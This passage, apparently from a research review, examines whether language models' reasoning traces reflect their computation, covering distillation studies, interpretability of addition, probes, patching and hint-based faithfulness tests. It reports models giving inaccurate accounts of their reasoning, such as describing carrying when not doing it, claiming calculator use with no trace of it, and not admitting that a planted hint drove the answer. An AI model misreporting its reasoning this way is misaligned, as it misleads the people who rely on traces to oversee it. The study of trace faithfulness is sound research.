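Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths could further weaken the link between valid traces and correct paths. After it, the accuracy of the Searchformer-style student trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on the kind of maze it had learned from, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

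A model can also produce a correct trace and then give a wrong answer. Bhambri and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B, after training on correct traces, did this in up to 51.8% of cases on CoTemp, 94.76% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. They describe these figures as shares of all samples, but the MARCO figure can't be, because 33.7% of all answers on MARCO were right. The figures would fit as shares of the correct traces.

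On that reading, the MARCO student answered correctly after only about 5% of its correct traces, so it did better after its wrong ones. If the traces had no influence on the answers, the two rates should be similar. Something else, such as the type of question or how answers were scored, probably affected both. The CoTemp result is more informative because the fact quoted in a correct trace normally contains the answer. Even after writing that fact, the student answered wrongly about half the time, though questions with several correct answers may explain some of these failures.

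The clearest case of answers improving while steps get worse comes from medical questions. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, was then given the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told to judge only the step's facts and ignore its tone. A clinical expert also checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

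| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Steps that Kimi-K2.6 judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| The same, where both students answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Steps that the expert judged wrong | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The teacher's steps were mostly right, so most of the student's errors were not copied from its training texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to support each claim. A teacher simulator would fail this way if it could predict the form of an explanation but not its facts. The original model had already ranked the right option second on 123 of the 159 questions that the 64-answer vote newly got right.

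The error rates depend on the judge. Two smaller judges also found more errors after training, but they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. Part of the rise in the error rate comes from the student writing fewer correct steps. Kimi-K2.6 counted about 2.4 wrong steps per question before training and 3.2 after, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The effect was smaller in Qwen students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It disappeared on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and reversed in Mistral-7B, a weaker model whose answers and steps both improved with training.

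Jiang and colleagues measured whether the steps were true, not whether they were faithful. A false step can still be faithful, since a false belief about a disease may be what led the student to its answer. They also tested whether the student had begun choosing its answer first and justifying it afterwards. The probability it assigned to its eventual answer before writing any trace fell from 0.75 to 0.64 with training, so a shift towards choosing first doesn't explain the extra errors. But 0.64 is well above chance with four options, so the student often already leaned towards its final answer.

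### Should people read traces as thinking?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that describing traces as thinking is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers into fruitless work. They draw on their own group's maze and question-answering studies and on Li and colleagues' work. They also argue that trust in an answer should come from checking the answer itself.

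They accept that traces improve accuracy, and they do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. They also accept that people can read some passages as reasoning, but think this may be an accident of training on human text, so users cannot rely on it. They also argue that R1's "aha" cannot mark a sudden change of internal state, because the next pass through the model differs only by that one token. This argument overlooks the pass that produced the "aha", which may have represented the failure of an earlier approach. Only an examination of that pass's internal states could settle whether it did.

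As an alternative, they suggest viewing a trace as text that the model adds to its own prompt. If $T$ is the task and $A$ is the added text, a useful trace satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid T, A) > \Pr(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

The inequality doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a person. It holds for a correct calculation and also for meaningless text that happens to help, so we can't use it to determine how a given trace helps.

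Results from small models trained from scratch may not apply to pretrained ones. This is a good objection to the maze results, since swapped traces lost their advantage in Qwen3-8B. It is a much weaker objection to the other experiments, which all used pretrained models. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 3 points on CoTemp when its training traces were incorrect, and the medical student model wrote more false steps as its answers improved.

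Another reply is that a trace's structure is part of its content. The order of the steps determines which earlier results each step can use, so shuffling them changes the argument, as does inserting steps from other problems. Li and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that any text of the right style will do. They don't show that students carry out the steps, because a student trained on coherent traces might only learn to write coherent text. Not all tasks need the structure, either. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which the gains remained when the explanations were shuffled, and even when they came after the answer, too late to help the model work it out.

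A student might also learn a general procedure from flawed examples. This could happen because, as the digit calculation shows, the correct digit can remain the best prediction even when most digits are random. The maze results offer some support, since 81.2% of the student's correct paths on Wilson mazes still came after valid traces when half of the training traces belonged to other mazes, although this counts only the mazes it solved. The explanation fails when every trace is swapped, because no training text then contains a search that fits its maze, and the students never wrote one.

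### Steps that people find easy to follow

Bhambri and colleagues also compared four kinds of trace for the CoTemp questions: R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations of them written afterwards, and the verified traces produced by rules. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. Training on the verified traces gave the lowest accuracy, and training on R1's traces gave the highest for every student except Qwen3-8B.

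A hundred people then rated traces on scales from 1 to 5, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person saw five questions with the model's answer and trace. They rated six statements about how easy the trace was to predict, follow and understand, and whether it fitted the passage. They also answered three questions about mental demand, effort and frustration. The table shows the published ratings averaged within each group.

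| Kind of trace | Ease of understanding (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.40 | 4.59 |
| Summaries | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.50 |
| Verified traces | 4.77 | 2.53 |

People thus preferred the traces that were worst for training. The examples suggest that R1's traces may have been more useful because they included extra working, which is tedious to read, and that this had little to do with whether the steps were true. R1 went through the employers one at a time and compared their dates with the period in question. The verified trace gave the type of overlap and the relevant fact but left out the comparison. A student trained on it had to make that comparison internally before writing the fact, whereas a student trained on R1's traces could do it in writing.

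The ratings don't show whether people can recognise a false or unfaithful trace. Nobody rated the incorrect traces, and the statements about faithfulness covered only whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the passage. The verified traces received their highest rating, 4.86, for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. Yet when Llama-3.2-1B, trained on such traces, wrote a correct trace for this dataset, it still gave the wrong answer about half the time.

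Kambhampati and colleagues describe a separate study by Palod and colleagues that tested trust directly. Participants saw answers they could not check themselves, some with a trace or a summary of one. Traces and summaries both raised trust whether or not the answer was correct, and participants accepted more wrong answers with either one than with the answer alone.

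## Does the model carry out the procedure that its trace describes?

Researchers can't tell from a correct trace whether the model followed it, or from a wrong one what the model did instead. To find out, they need a task like addition, where they know the procedure in the trace and every intermediate value it should produce, so they can look for those values inside the model.

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, counting from the right, and let $c_i$ be the carry that enters the column, with $c_0 = 0$. The school method computes

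$$r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad y_i = r_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor r_i / 10 \rfloor$$

where $y_i$ is the digit to write and $c_{i+1}$ is the carry into the next column. For 36 + 59, the ones column gives 6 + 9 = 15, so the method writes 5 and carries 1. The tens column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. Only the carry passes from one column to the next, so a model that follows this method has to keep it somewhere, either in its internal states or in the text.

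### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic described in its Transformer Circuits Thread how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum when it answers immediately. The analysis breaks the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that researchers can match to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. It then estimates which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

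The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person recalls 6 + 9 from memory. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

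This method does not require carrying a 1. Someone who forgot to carry in the school method would get 85, but this method's rough estimate rules out that answer.

An intervention supports part of this account. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps determine the last digit, at least in that setting.

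The researchers also had the model answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how it produced 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before. The model described the school method, but the computation they could trace was different.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own methods for doing the arithmetic.

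However, this explanation was not a reasoning trace. The model had already answered without writing any steps, so the explanation played no part in reaching 95. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it might have read the 1 back and used it in the tens column.

In the same research, one trace did match the computation. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and its features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. On another problem, it wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but the researchers found no evidence of such a calculation.

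Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may be artifacts of the tools. So the model might represent a carry in a part of the computation the researchers didn't see. They also studied a finished model, so the finding can't show which stage of training produced the mismatch.

### Addition at three stages of training

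Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers have published the checkpoints and the data used at each training stage. The first checkpoint had completed SFT. The second had also completed preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and the third was the final model, after RLVR. The SFT checkpoint is the closest of the three to a student that learned to reason only by imitation.

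Dalton gave each checkpoint 384 addition problems with two-, four- and six-digit numbers. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked for a step-by-step solution. On the 290 problems where the SFT and final models finished both kinds of response, the SFT model was 86.6% accurate without written steps and the final model 86.9%. With steps, the SFT model reached 89.0% and the final model 93.1%. The final model gained 3.8 points more from writing steps, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.1 to 9.7.

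The models had probably not memorised the longer sums. A search of the public data from all three stages found only one of 98 distinct four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. The search did not cover pretraining data.

Some of the errors would be surprising if the model followed the school method. Sums with a carry in every column were the easiest for all three checkpoints (96.8% to 100% accuracy). The hardest sums had digits that suggested carrying but no long chain of carries (65.6% to 73.8%). However, a sum with a carry in every column, such as 9999 + 1, may be easy to recognise.

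The school method also produces the answer's digits from right to left. When Dalton asked for the digits in that order, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for the SFT model and from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final model. These figures combine responses with and without written steps and come from different sets of sums. The unfamiliar format may also have lowered accuracy, so the drop is only weak evidence that the models used another method.

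### Reading the carry from internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. Dalton trained probes on the SFT and final models and tested whether they could identify the carry in new problems. Each probe used the states at one layer and one position in the text. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over the models' 32 layers. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value.

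| Carry | Position in the text | Baseline | SFT model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the column | End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Entering the column | Two-thirds through the trace | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Entering the column | Answer digits | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Leaving the column | End of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Leaving the column | Two-thirds through the trace | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
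| Leaving the column | Answer digits | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |

The probes decoded carries about equally well in both models, so the later training stages had no noticeable effect on decoding. The probes did best at the end of the prompt or at the answer. Partway through the trace, where a model following its written steps would need the carries, the probes did little better than guessing. But Dalton probed at a fixed fraction of the way through the trace, so the model may have been working on a different column from the one being probed.

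Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses a carry. A column produces a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. The incoming carry matters only when the digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. A probe with access to the sizes of the two digits could therefore compute most outgoing carries itself, even if the model never computes them.

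*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting models, reports that what looked like a signal for the carry in a Llama model was probably the tens digit of the answer. The two always varied together in that test.

Other studies have found signs of arithmetic in models' internal states. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that a model's states during addition form groups according to the digit it is about to write and, within each group, according to the incoming carry. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that learning to predict text can produce internal structure that "functionally resembles a computation procedure". Its evidence includes classifiers that identify the correct digit from a model's internal states at several stages of training. Both findings are compatible with a model performing written arithmetic, but neither shows that it uses the carry stated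 in its trace.

### Changing the carry from inside

A stronger test is to change the suspected carry and see whether the answer changes to match. *Activation patching* does this by replacing some of a model's internal states with the corresponding states from another problem.

In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues patched the components responsible for the tens digit in 347 + 231 = 578 with their states from 347 + 482 = 829. In the second sum, the tens column gives 12, so 2 goes in the tens place and 1 carries into the hundreds. The patched answer would be 628 if these components controlled both the digit and the carry, or 528 if they controlled only the digit. Dalton says that patches of this kind failed to adjust carries properly.

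Dalton's own interventions used pairs of problems in which the carry should change only one digit. An invented example is the pair 1124 + 2233 = 3357 and 1129 + 2238 = 3367. The ones columns add to 7 and 17, so both answers end in 7, but only the second sum carries a 1 into the tens column. Exchanging the carries should turn the first answer into 3367 and the second into 3357.

Dalton tried three methods:

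- *Steering.* Dalton shifted the model's state in the direction that the probe used to distinguish a carry from no carry. On 73 problems, this had no more effect than shifting it in random directions.
- *Swapping a learned part of the state.* An optimisation procedure used 1,024 pairs of problems to find the part of the state that should be swapped to exchange the carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final model, or one case and eight.
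- *Activation patching.* Dalton replaced the states of the eight tokens before the relevant column at layer 27. This never gave the full predicted answer in 64 new pairs.

The swap in the second test replaced about half of the state. In the SFT model, it also changed other digits in more than a third of cases, so it did not isolate the carry.

In an exploratory test on 15 pairs of naturally written traces, patching made the predicted digit slightly more likely. The carry may therefore have some effect at the patched positions, but not enough to control the answer.

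Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over more tokens or layers, or stored in a form that these methods cannot isolate. The learned swap may also have failed for another reason. Its prompts contained completed columns of working, followed by a sentence stating the next carry, so a model could have read the carry from the text regardless of the swap. In that case, the failure would be compatible with scratchpad use.

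A written step may also contain smaller steps that the trace leaves out. Dalton used the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which word an internal state would lead the model to write. Just before the result in "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens ranked 14 above 15 at every checkpoint, as if the model had added 6 and 8 but not yet the carried 1. This was one selected example, and the lens had been fitted to an earlier version of the model.

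### Exchanging traces between checkpoints

Dalton next tested whether a trace written by one checkpoint helped another. The receiving model got the question and the trace, cut off just before the final answer, and had to complete the response. On 77 four- and six-digit problems, every receiving checkpoint was more accurate with traces from the final model than with traces from the SFT or preference-tuned models.

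A separate test used 100 easier problems, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers.

| Receiving model | With SFT traces | With final-model traces | With no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| Final | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The final model's traces were again better than the SFT model's, but both receiving models did best without a trace. The SFT model's traces had originally led to the correct answer on 90 problems, and the final model's on 97. The receiving model's accuracy was always within two points of these figures.

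A model could produce the same pattern by copying the result from the last lines of the trace, since a column-by-column solution has usually produced every digit by then. Dalton acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the receiving models calculated from the trace, checked it or extracted an answer from it.

The wrong traces strongly affected the models' answers. On 10 problems, the SFT model's trace led to a wrong answer, although both models could solve the problem without a trace. When given these traces, the SFT model gave the same wrong answer on all 10 problems. The final model did so on seven and gave the correct answer on the other three.

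Stopping the trace early also affected the answers. When Dalton stopped it two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer, accuracy was only 17% to 22%. In a further analysis of the harder problems, the models could often answer correctly before the trace began, but became much less accurate after the first few steps and recovered near the end.

These models therefore did not behave as if they had the finished answer ready throughout and were only reciting the explanation. But they might still have held information about the answer internally, because an unfinished trace can make a partial result a natural continuation even when the model has that information.

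### Hiding the carry steps

Transformers use *attention* to bring information from earlier tokens into the computation at the current one. *Attention suppression* prevents later tokens from drawing directly on a chosen part of the trace, while leaving the text in place. Dalton split traces into short steps, hid one at a time from the later text and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities changed. The importance of step $i$ was

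$$\text{importance}(i) = \max\left(\max_{j>i} D(i \to j),\; D(i \to \text{answer})\right)$$

Here $D(i \to j)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token in step $j$, a measure of how much the probabilities change when step $i$ is hidden. A high score means the step strongly affects the answer or at least one later step, but hiding the step does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

Steps that used a carry had higher importance scores in the preference-tuned and final models than in the SFT model, while repetitions of the question and formatting scored low in all three. But the later models were generally more sensitive to hidden steps. Hiding a step changed the next step's probabilities by an average of 0.751 in the SFT model and 1.424 in the final model. For steps at least 11 places later, the averages were 0.011 and 0.022. The changes were about twice as large in the final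 model at both distances, so its higher scores for carry steps may not mean that it relied on carries in particular.

To see whether hiding carries changed the answers, Dalton had the models continue 51 traces begun by the final model. Hiding only the step that used a carry was not much more disruptive than hiding a random step. A model could still find the carry in the preceding step. In 36 + 59, for example, hiding "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" leaves "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" visible.

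Dalton therefore hid both the step that produced the carry and the step that used it. In the final model, this changed the relevant digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair of steps. The SFT model showed a similar tendency, but the result was uncertain, and Dalton found no significant difference in effect size between the two models.

The accuracy of the whole answer gives a somewhat different picture.

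| Model continuing the trace | Nothing hidden | Random pair hidden | Carry pair hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference-tuned | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Hiding the carry pair lowered accuracy more than hiding a random pair did, by 32 points in the SFT model and 25 in the final model. These figures are no evidence that only the final model used the written carries. They may be unreliable, though, because the percentages don't fit a sample of 51 problems and Dalton doesn't explain the discrepancy.

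Hiding the carry pair also changed digits in other columns and made the models less likely to finish normally, so some of the damage may have come from disrupting the trace in general. But the results are better evidence than the probes that the models used their scratchpads, because hiding the written carries affected what the models wrote next.

The experiments cannot show whether imitation or reinforcement caused the differences between checkpoints because, as Dalton points out, the training stages differed in their data and other choices as well as in their objectives. The study also covers one model family at one size and mostly concerns addition. In subtraction, the importance of the borrowing steps differed less between checkpoints.

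Dalton mainly analysed completed traces, and the final model often failed to stop. The final model completed both kinds of response on only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, compared with 127 for the SFT model. Its results may therefore come from an easier subset of the problems.

### Attention to the same sentences

A student might learn which parts of a trace to use by learning to attend to the same sentences as its teacher. Attention is divided among many units called heads. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) identified "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few sentences in a trace. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen ones.

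*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) used these heads to compare a student, Llama-3.2-3B, with its teacher, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, and the researchers ranked the sentences by how much attention each model's receiver heads gave them. They did this before and after training the student on the teacher's traces.

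| Measure of agreement with the teacher | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of all sentences, MATH | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences, MATH | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Ranking of all sentences, MMLU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the top five sentences, MMLU | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The first measure is a rank correlation. The second divides the number of sentences in both top-five lists by the number in either, so the increases mean that the lists share roughly half a sentence more. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's important sentences, but they did not compare this student with one trained on other reasoning texts, and it already agreed strongly with the teacher before training.

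Greater agreement in attention does not show that the student carries out the written procedure. Attention shows where a computation can take information from, but not what it does with that information. A student could attend to "carry 1" to add the 1 to the next column, or only to choose wording for the next sentence. In this experiment, both models read finished traces and did not have to solve anything. Many of the sentences they attended to also contained plans or self-checks rather than calculations.

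*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) provides more direct evidence that what a model attends to can differ from what it uses. Saha Roy trained student models to choose diagnosis codes for hospital patients. Some learned only from a teacher's traces, while others also learned to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher when choosing a code. The students trained on attention as well attended more to the evidence that human coders had marked, on 220 of 228 Spanish case reports and 260 of 264 American discharge summaries.

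Saha Roy then deleted the marked evidence. On the Spanish reports, this weakened the second group's choices by only 1.4 percentage points more than the first group's, relative to the original strength of each choice. On the American summaries, the difference was 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The students had learned to look at the evidence much more, but their decisions depended on it only slightly more, if at all.

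In the same study, Saha Roy tested how much of a decision a student's 40 most influential heads could carry by copying their outputs into a run on another patient's record and measuring how much of the original choice returned. In one student, SmolLM3-3B, 41.6% returned before training for choices between similar codes. Ordinary trace distillation raised this to between 47.6% and 53.2%, depending on numerical precision, and adding attention training raised it to 77.1%. Saha Roy does not claim that either student copied the teacher's algorithm.

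*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) compared the internal methods of a teacher and student more directly. The models had to remember which object was in which box, and the comparison focused on the attention heads known to matter for this task. Training the student only on the teacher's answers raised the similarity between the two models' representations in these heads from 0.37 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the heads' causal effects from 0.18 to 0.27. Training the student to match the teacher's representations as well raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.55.

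Copying the teacher's output was therefore a weak way to copy its method in this task. However, the outputs were short answers. A written trace includes more intermediate results, so it might constrain a student's computation more tightly, but the experiment did not test this.

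## Does the answer depend on the trace, and does the trace name what decided the answer?

Behavioural tests require only the prompt, the trace and the answer, so researchers can run them on many more models and tasks than they can with experiments on internal states. Some measure reliance, either by altering the trace or by tracking the model's confidence as the trace grows. Others, called cue tests, measure one aspect of faithfulness by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace reports that the hint changed the answer.

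### Altering the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four tests and tried them on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 traces for each question.

- *Early answering*: cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for an answer.
- *Adding mistakes*: replace one sentence with a faulty version and let the model write the rest of the trace from there.
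- *Paraphrasing*: reword the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
- *Filler tokens*: replace the whole trace with rows of dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. After an added mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

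For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original trace remained. The area above this curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and larger if the answer depends on more of the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
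| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on a trace when it is worse at answering without one. But high reliance did not always come with a large gain in accuracy. LogiQA ranked second in measured reliance, yet writing a trace raised accuracy there by only about one point.

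Filler tokens did not help this model, and paraphrasing made little difference to its accuracy. Its traces therefore seem to have helped through their ordinary content rather than through extra positions for computing or a code hidden in the wording. The mistake test is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same, because the model may have corrected the mistake.

### Putting a hint into the prompt

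Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, state its condition precisely. If $M$ gives the model's answer, $q$ is a question and $h_B$ is a hint that points to option B, a case counts only if

$$M(q) = A \quad \text{and} \quad M(q + h_B) = B$$

A typical hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Another language model then judges whether the trace attributes the answer to the hint. A trace that only repeats the professor's opinion does not meet this criterion.

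The test lets the experimenter know one factor that decided the answer, which is usually not possible. However, it doesn't reveal the rest of the computation, and some answers change by chance. When Chua and Evans added a neutral phrase instead of a hint, models switched answers on 1% to 4% of questions, compared with roughly 10% to 30% for most hints.

### How often a trace changes the first answer

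*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied both approaches to eight models. Three were instruction-tuned with SFT and human feedback, two had further reinforcement learning for reasoning, and three were R1-Distill models. The nine multiple-choice test sets included commonsense questions (CSQA), yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), story puzzles (MuSR), sections of the American law school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

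For a trace with steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$, they measured the model's confidence in its eventual answer after each step:

$$c_i = \Pr(\text{final answer} \mid \text{prompt}, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

To get each value, they stopped the trace after step $i$, told the model to answer from its reasoning so far, and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The value $c_0$ is the model's confidence before it has written anything.

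On average, the distilled models' final answers differed from their first answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for those trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the instruction-tuned models' confidence barely changed during the trace. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply near the end and frequently at the last step.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late rise as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole trace. The rise could also come from the models copying the conclusion, which the last step of a trace usually states. The answer would still depend on the earlier steps if they had produced that conclusion, but the curve alone cannot show whether they did.

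### Can distilled models answer before they write?

The 65% may reflect poor first answers more than useful traces. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the trace for three 32-billion-parameter models.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
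| MuSR, team allocation | 58 → 56 | 61 → 75 | 22 → 89 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 86 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

CSQA has five options and StrategyQA has two, so the distilled model's first answers on these sets were no better than guesses. The 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter distilled models were close to chance on nearly every set. A model that guesses among $k$ options and then gives a final answer unrelated to its guess will change its answer with probability $(k-1)/k$. This is 50% for two options and 80% for five, so random first answers alone could produce an average change rate of 65%.

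R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could answer most of the LSAT reading questions at once, and it got 86% right both before and after writing its trace. It therefore changed at most 28% of its answers, made up of the 14% that were wrong at first and another 14% that were right. That maximum is close to the averages for the other two kinds of model. On GPQA, QwQ-32B and the distilled model started within two points of each other and gained almost the same amount.

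The distilled model may have scored 19% on CSQA because it had little practice at answering immediately, since DeepSeek trained it mainly on texts in which a trace comes before the answer. Lack of knowledge is probably not the reason, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came from the same pretrained checkpoint and scored 87% without a trace. But lack of practice would not explain why the distilled model did so well on the LSAT reading questions, and the prompt format may also have mattered.

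Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how evenly the models' first probabilities were spread across the options, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (spread evenly). On CSQA, the distilled models averaged 0.59 and the other two groups 0.14 and 0.13. Because the distilled models' accuracy was at chance, a value of 0.59 means that they favoured some options for reasons unrelated to the right answer, perhaps a preference for certain letters.

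So the distilled models did rely on their traces, but the change rate is weak evidence that they worked out the answers in writing. On commonsense questions, the trace may mainly have helped the model state what it already knew. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a trace from another question and measuring how much of the 67-point gain on CSQA remained.

Written working is a better explanation for the results on the analytical reasoning questions. All three models started between 34% and 40% on these. The instruction-tuned model gained only 2 points from its trace, while the distilled model gained 43 and QwQ-32B gained 53. Imitation and reinforcement learning thus both seem to produce traces that help with such problems.

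### Do distilled models admit using a hint?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran cue tests with two hints: a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in a metadata tag before the question. Their score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention using the hint, adjusted for random switches. Suppose 10 answers switch to the hinted option, 2 of them by chance, and 4 of the traces mention using the hint. The raw share is 0.40. Dividing it by 0.80, the share of switches not due to chance, gives a score of 0.50.

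| Model | Professor, CSQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CSQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-tuned models | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B (reinforcement learning) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
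| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Distilled models acknowledged the professor hint about as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning, and far more often than the instruction-tuned ones. They acknowledged the metadata hint less often than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Part of that gap comes from size, since the two smaller distilled models almost never acknowledged the hint, but the 32-billion-parameter distilled model also acknowledged it less often than the two models of its size trained with reinforcement learning.

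Chua and Evans tested both the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and the checkpoint it started from, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the model can be compared before and after distillation. Besides the professor hint, they used a hint in which a black square marks the correct option in several example questions and then appears beside an option in the real question.

| Model | Admits the professor hint | Admits the black square |
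|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| R1 | 59.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| The same model after distillation from R1 | 48% | 9% |

Imitation therefore brought the rate at which the student admitted using the professor hint much closer to the teacher's. (Chua and Evans describe the original Llama model's rate as near 0%, but their full results give 7.7%.) R1's traces are unlikely to have contained many questions with planted hints, so the student probably learned a more general habit of discussing whatever is in the prompt.

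Such a habit can produce false admissions as well as true ones. When R1 attributed its answer to the professor, the hint had changed the answer in 63% of cases. In the rest, the test did not count the answer as a switch. Chua and Evans did not report this figure for the distilled models.

They suspect that training with reward models, which score a whole response according to human preferences, discourages models from admitting that they used a hint. To test this, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, and it usually preferred the one that did not admit using the hint. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that companies use, but the result is consistent with the low scores of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek did not train its distilled models with reward models after imitation.

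### Admission rates by training method

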